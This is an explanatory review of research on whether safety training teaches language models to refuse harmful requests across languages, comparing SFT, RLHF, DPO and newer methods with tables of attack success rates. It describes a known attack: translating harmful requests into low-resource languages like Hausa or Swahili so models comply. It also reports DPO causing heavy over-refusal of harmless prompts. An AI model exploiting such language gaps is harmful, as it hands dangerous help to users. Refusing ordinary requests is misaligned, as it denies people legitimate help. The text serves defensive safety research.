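Translating a request changes nearly everything about it except its meaning, whereas putting it in the past tense changes the meaning slightly. A model that has learned what makes a request for help with a burglary harmful should therefore refuse it in any language it understands well, but a model that has learned to react to English phrases may refuse in English and comply in Hausa. Safety data are mostly in English and don't cover most other languages. According to *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), languages other than English made up only 3% of the SFT data for Llama 3.

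Translating a harmful request can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. For *The Language Barrier* (2024), Shen, Tan and colleagues translated harmful requests into 18 languages in 2023, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. In the nine high-resource languages, such as French and Chinese, which have plenty of text for training, at most 2% of GPT-4's relevant answers were harmful. The share rose to between 25% and 38% in the nine low-resource languages, such as Hausa and Urdu.

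Tests in other languages don't fully isolate the effect of safety training, because translation software makes mistakes, especially in low-resource languages, and a model may fail because it reads a language such as Hausa badly. Between 18% and 35% of GPT-4's answers in the low-resource languages were irrelevant to the request.

Researchers can test whether refusals transfer by giving a model safety training only in English and then testing it in another language. If the model was instead trained on data translated into that language, they are testing whether the method can teach refusals there directly, which is an easier task if the translations are good.

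### English data and translated data

Shen and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2-7B with both SFT and RLHF. They used Anthropic's public preference dataset, either in English or translated into all ten test languages. For RLHF, they started from the SFT model and ran 1,000 steps of PPO. They also trained models only on data in Kamba, a low-resource language of Kenya.

The table shows the harmful rate, which is the share of relevant answers that were harmful. The middle column is the average rate for Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the last column is the average for Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu.

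| Training | English | Four other high-resource languages | Five low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 86% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| SFT, English only | 43% | 71.3% | 79.6% |
| RLHF, English only | 60% | 70.3% | 79.2% |
| SFT, translated | 52% | 58.8% | 70.6% |
| RLHF, translated | 63% | 66.8% | 78.0% |
| SFT, Kamba only | 79% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30% | 37.0% | 57.0% |

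English-only SFT halved the rate of harmful responses in English but lowered it by only 4 points in the other high-resource languages and by less than a point in the low-resource ones. English-only RLHF transferred just as poorly. Translated data helped more, particularly with SFT, which lowered the rate in Hausa from 89% to 69%. Training on Kamba alone did not help even in Kamba, where the rate was 74% before SFT and 75% after.

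In both versions of the experiment, RLHF raised the model's average harmful rate above that of the SFT model it started from. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the reward model. Given a good answer and a bad one, their multilingual reward model picked the good one 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, where chance is 50%. PPO therefore had almost no useful signal in Hausa or Kamba. But RLHF also raised the rate in English, from 43% to 60% in the English-only version, so the problem was not limited to low-resource languages. These results are evidence against RLHF with a poor reward model rather than against RLHF in general.

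The harmful rate also leaves out irrelevant answers, and the models that the researchers trained gave mostly irrelevant ones. After SFT on translated data, only 37.8% of answers in high-resource languages and 28.2% in low-resource languages addressed the request. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all requests that got a harmful answer:

$$\frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}} \times \frac{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}{\text{all answers}} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{all answers}}$$

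This way of counting nearly eliminates SFT's lead over RLHF. With translated data, models trained by either method gave harmful answers to about 22% of requests in high-resource languages, down from 25% for the base model. In low-resource languages, the share was 20% for both the base model and SFT, and 18% for RLHF. SFT's measured advantage therefore depends on how one counts answers that make no sense.

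The absolute rates may also be unreliable. GPT-4 judged 30% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's English answers harmful here, though Qi and colleagues found no harmful answers from the same model to direct requests. GPT-4 was instructed to label an answer harmful if it engaged with the request on-topic, so it may have counted some cautious answers as harmful.

Shen and colleagues attribute the failure in low-resource languages to pretraining. They argue that the base model was about equally harmful in high- and low-resource languages, and that a gap appeared during safety training even when every language had the same amount of safety data. Because unequal safety data can't explain the gap, they conclude that the model was pretrained on too little text in the low-resource languages to learn from the safety examples.

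To test this, they applied the same SFT to ALMA, a version of Llama-2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama-2's in both the low-resource and the high-resource languages, so the extra text did not narrow the gap between them. Pretraining may still be the bottleneck, but this experiment gives little support for that.

### When training in English is enough

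English-only preference training has carried over to other languages much better for a different task. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to make models less likely to continue a text with insults, slurs or obscenities. They trained on 24,576 English examples, each with a toxic continuation and a harmless one. They tested six models on toxic openings in 17 languages, sampling 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each opening.

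For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over the languages. For Llama-3-8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. Toxicity may have fallen less in the larger models because the researchers updated under 2% of the parameters in models with 7 or 8 billion.

Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT for the reason. They treat each MLP layer as a collection of neurons. If $a$ is the layer's input, its output is

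$$\text{MLP}(a) = \sum_j g(k_j^\top a)\, v_j$$

Here $k_j$ is the pattern that neuron $j$ detects, $v_j$ is what the neuron adds to the output when it detects that pattern, and $g$ passes on strong matches and mostly blocks weak ones. A neuron might detect a hostile context and make obscene words more probable.

The researchers used a toxicity classifier trained on English comments to pick the 100 neurons whose $v_j$ looked most toxic. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English text. Several promoted related words in many languages, and the group was active on toxic openings in many of the 17 languages. Turning down these 36 of the 196,608 neurons cut the average toxicity score across all the languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO in English also made them less active in every language, including Spanish and Korean, because the languages share these neurons.

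Toxicity fell most in languages that mGPT represents much as it does English. The researchers measured this similarity by checking how often they could match a sentence to its English translation using only the model's internal activity. Matching accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. The reduction was largest in Spanish, Dutch and other close relatives of English, and smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech.

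This doesn't show that DPO transfers better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because the study had no SFT baseline. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which SFT for detoxification transferred poorly between languages, but that work used different models, including one built for translation.

The result also carries over only partly to refusals. A model can avoid toxicity by not using certain words, but instructions for a burglary may contain no offensive words, so the model has to recognize the purpose of the request to refuse it. Li and colleagues contrast their finding with the limited transfer that other researchers report for harmful instructions. Their toxicity scorer also didn't support low-resource languages, where refusals fail most often. The mechanism does carry over. If a model uses the same internal features for harm in every language, a method that acts on those features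 in English should work in the other languages too.

### SFT and DPO in ten languages

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, compared SFT and DPO on four chat models that already refused most harmful requests in English. They trained the models on harmful requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested them on those languages plus six others. GPT-4o wrote a safe and an unsafe answer to each request. Both methods used the same requests and safe answers, and DPO also used the unsafe answers.

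Their own method is a form of on-policy self-distillation. While the student answers a request in, say, Bengali, the teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali. The loss gives extra weight to tokens where the teacher's prediction is confident and the student's differs.

On MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests translated by people, the average attack success rate on Qwen3-8B was 17.1% after SFT, 19.5% after DPO and 10.0% after on-policy self-distillation. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rates were 8.5%, 8.4% and 2.0%. Swahili, which was not in the training data, distorts these averages. On three of the four models, its rates after SFT and DPO were far higher than those of any other language. Each cell in the table gives the average for the other nine languages, followed by the rate for Swahili.

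| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | On-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.5 / 99.1 | 6.4 / 98.7 | 4.9 / 97.5 | 2.9 / 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.5 / 94.9 | 8.3 / 96.2 | 11.1 / 94.9 | 3.6 / 67.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.9 / 32.1 | 18.4 / 94.9 | 18.1 / 24.4 | 2.4 / 3.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15.8 / 69.5 | 3.8 / 50.8 | 3.5 / 53.3 | 1.8 / 4.1 |

In languages other than Swahili, SFT and DPO were within 3 points of each other on every model, and neither led consistently, even though DPO also learns from examples of bad answers.

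In Swahili, the results varied by model and test. SFT made Llama-2-7B-Chat much worse, but DPO did not. On a second set of requests, from PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed 33.6% of the time in Swahili after SFT and 68.2% of the time after DPO, although the two versions had almost the same failure rates in the other nine languages.

In these rates, an answer counts as a successful attack if it is unsafe or nonsense. For Qwen3-8B after on-policy self-distillation, 61.0% of the Swahili answers on MultiJail were nonsense and only 6.7% were unsafe. Qin and colleagues give no such breakdown for SFT and DPO, so it is unclear how many of those failures were dangerous. They do say that nonsense was a major factor only for the two Qwen models in Swahili.

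SFT also did the most damage to other abilities. On multiple-choice knowledge questions in 15 languages, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.2% before training, 17.7% after SFT, 41.5% after DPO and 48.2% after on-policy self-distillation. Guessing would give 25%, so the SFT model must often have failed to give a usable answer. SFT's effect on this model's refusals may therefore be partly a side effect of a general loss of ability.

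The study also isolates the effect of who wrote the training text, which the work on OPSA and ThinkSafe did not do because the two methods also differed in their loss. Qin and colleagues trained a second version of their method on text from the teacher, keeping the teacher's information and the loss the same. On MultiJail, the average attack success rate was 5.9% with the student's text and 10.4% with the teacher's on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 2.5% against 8.9% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. On the two newer models, the versions were within a percentage point of each other, and on PKU-SafeRLHF the teacher's text did slightly better on both. On-policy sampling can evidently help by itself, but not on every model.

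Most of the method's lead over SFT and DPO must come from something else, since even the version trained on the teacher's text beat both on average on all four models. A likely source is the English version of the request, which the teacher is given. When the researchers removed it and left only the instruction to reason, the average rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 2.0% to 8.0%, about the same as after SFT or DPO.

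### Two other comparisons

In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference between SFT and DPO. They translated 100 English preference pairs about safety into six languages with Google Translate and trained every method on all 700 pairs. Their method, MPO, learns from comparisons like DPO, but it uses the model's behaviour in English as the standard for the other languages. The table shows average attack success rates on six languages of MultiJail and on a test that mixes several languages within each request.

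| Model and test | Before | SFT | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MultiJail | 31.9% | 22.3% | 14.7% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mixed languages | 18.1% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 11.0% | 10.1% | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, mixed languages | 4.8% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 1.9% |

DPO clearly beat SFT on the Llama model, as it did in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, but not on Gemma. Even on Llama, DPO had little advantage in Swahili, the hardest language, although Swahili was in the training data this time. The model's failure rate in Swahili was 37.8% before training, 39.4% after SFT, 37.1% after DPO and 10.8% after MPO.

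Preference methods also differed more from each other than DPO did from SFT. Zhao and colleagues tried eight standard preference methods, and two of them, rDPO and CPO, left the Llama model with higher rates on MultiJail (33.3% and 44.2%) than it had before training. They suggest that poor translations caused this, because preference methods are sensitive to errors in the data.

Tests by Qin and colleagues only partly confirmed MPO's lead. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MPO averaged 11.8% on MultiJail, where lower is better. That was worse than both SFT and DPO, although MPO did far better than both in Swahili (14.9%).

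Lim and colleagues trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama-3-8B for Southeast Asian languages, to refuse toxic prompts in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore that borrows from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They built the prompts from local forum posts, half toxic and half harmless. Because they both trained and tested on Singlish, their study measures how well each method teaches refusals in a new language variety rather than how well refusals transfer.

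The table again gives $J$, here the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused.

| Training | Answers flagged as toxic | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 9 |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% | 97 |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% | 73 |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% | 23 |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% | 99 |
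| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% | 75 |
| SFT, then KTO on harmful prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% | 69 |

SFT alone did nearly as well as any other method. DPO did badly because it refused most harmless prompts, largely as a result of its training data. DPO needs pairs of answers, and Lim and colleagues had pairs only for the toxic prompts, so refusing was always the right response in DPO's data. When they removed the harmless prompts from KTO's training data, wrongful refusals rose from 1.0% to 30.6%. A developer with few paired examples in a language might reasonably prefer SFT or KTO, but the result doesn't show that DPO would over-refuse with balanced data.

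The toxicity column is less reliable. After SFT, the model refused 98.5% of harmful prompts, yet the detector flagged 9.8% of its answers as toxic. Those figures add up to 108.3%, so at least 8.3% of the answers counted as both refusals and toxic. A refusal that repeats the offensive term might set off the detector. KTO's lower toxicity rate is therefore weak evidence that it made the model safer than SFT did.

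### Why refusals fail in some languages

The simplest explanation is that models are bad at some languages. They may misread the request, or understand it but be unable to write a sensible refusal. In an example from Qin and colleagues, Qwen3-8B mistook a Swahili question about sexual exploitation for one about the cost of a wedding, as did the version trained with DPO. After on-policy self-distillation, the model correctly identified the request as harmful in its English chain of thought, but its final answer in Swahili was nonsense.

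Comparing Qwen3-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct suggests that writing in a language can be harder for a model than understanding it. Before safety training, Qwen3-8B solved 31.2% of a set of mathematics problems in Swahili, and the Llama model solved 30.4%. The answers are just numbers, so the two models seem to understand Swahili about equally well, at least for school mathematics. Yet after the same self-distillation, Qwen3-8B failed on 67.6% of harmful Swahili requests and the Llama model on 4.1%.

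Weak ability also explains why the reward model did no better than chance and why training on Kamba alone failed. It does not explain the French results, because the base version of Llama-2-7B gave relevant answers to more requests in French (39%) than in English (26%). After Shen and colleagues trained it to refuse in English, its harmful rate halved in English but rose from 70% to 76% in French. The model did not apply in French what it had learned about harm in English.

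This points to another explanation, that the model represents harm in other languages at least partly separately from harm in English. In the small transformers that Jain and colleagues studied, safety training affected only inputs that produced internal activity similar to that of the unsafe training prompts. A translated harmful request could therefore avoid refusal if it produced activity too different from that of harmful English requests.

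Zhao and colleagues measured something related. For a request $x$ with a safe answer $y_w$ and an unsafe answer $y_l$, they calculated how much more probable the model finds the safe answer, averaged per token:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap between safe and unsafe answers was 1.58 in English, so a typical token of the safe answer was about 4.9 times as probable as one of the unsafe answer. The gap was 0.36 in Chinese and 0.05 in Swahili, where the ratio was only 1.05. Attack success rates rose from 9% in English to 22% in Chinese and 57% in Swahili. MPO trains the model to match the English gap in other languages. When the researchers used the Bengali gap as the standard instead, the average attack success rate on MultiJail rose to 58.2%.

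A small gap fits either explanation, though. The model may not link the Swahili request to harm, or its Swahili may be too poor to rank any two answers. The correlation that Li and colleagues found has the same problem, because the languages least aligned with English also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data.

The teacher's results in the self-distillation study help more to separate the two explanations. The teacher has the same weights as the untrained model and must still answer in the target language, but it can read the request in English. This lowered the average attack success rate on MultiJail from 21.2% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 21.7% to 5.7% for Qwen3-8B. So for most of these languages, the models could already write an acceptable answer and only failed to connect the request to what they had learned in English. Even in Swahili, where Qwen3-8B failed 94.9%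 of the time, its teacher failed at most 57% of the time, since the teacher's average over ten languages was 5.7%. The instruction to reason in English probably also helped.

The shared toxic neurons show that models don't keep languages entirely separate. Qin and colleagues also tried steering the model along a refusal direction, on the assumption that languages share one, but this changed the average on MultiJail by less than 2 points on each of the four models. Either the shared direction is not enough to produce refusals in weaker languages, or the steering was too mild.

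If refusals fail in a language because the model can barely read or write it, neither SFT nor a reward will help much until the model has trained on more text in that language. Online reinforcement learning has an extra weakness, since a reward model built on the same base model will be just as bad at the language. SFT can at least use refusals written by a competent translator.

If a model knows a language but doesn't connect requests in it to harm, the training prompts should include that language, and the training signal should come from English. On-policy self-distillation does this by imitation and MPO does it through comparisons. Both improved on ordinary SFT and DPO in Swahili on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The same idea could work for RLHF if the reward model scored an English translation of each answer. Li and colleagues cite research on summarization in which reward models trained in English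 were used successfully for training in other languages, but none of these five studies tried this for refusals.
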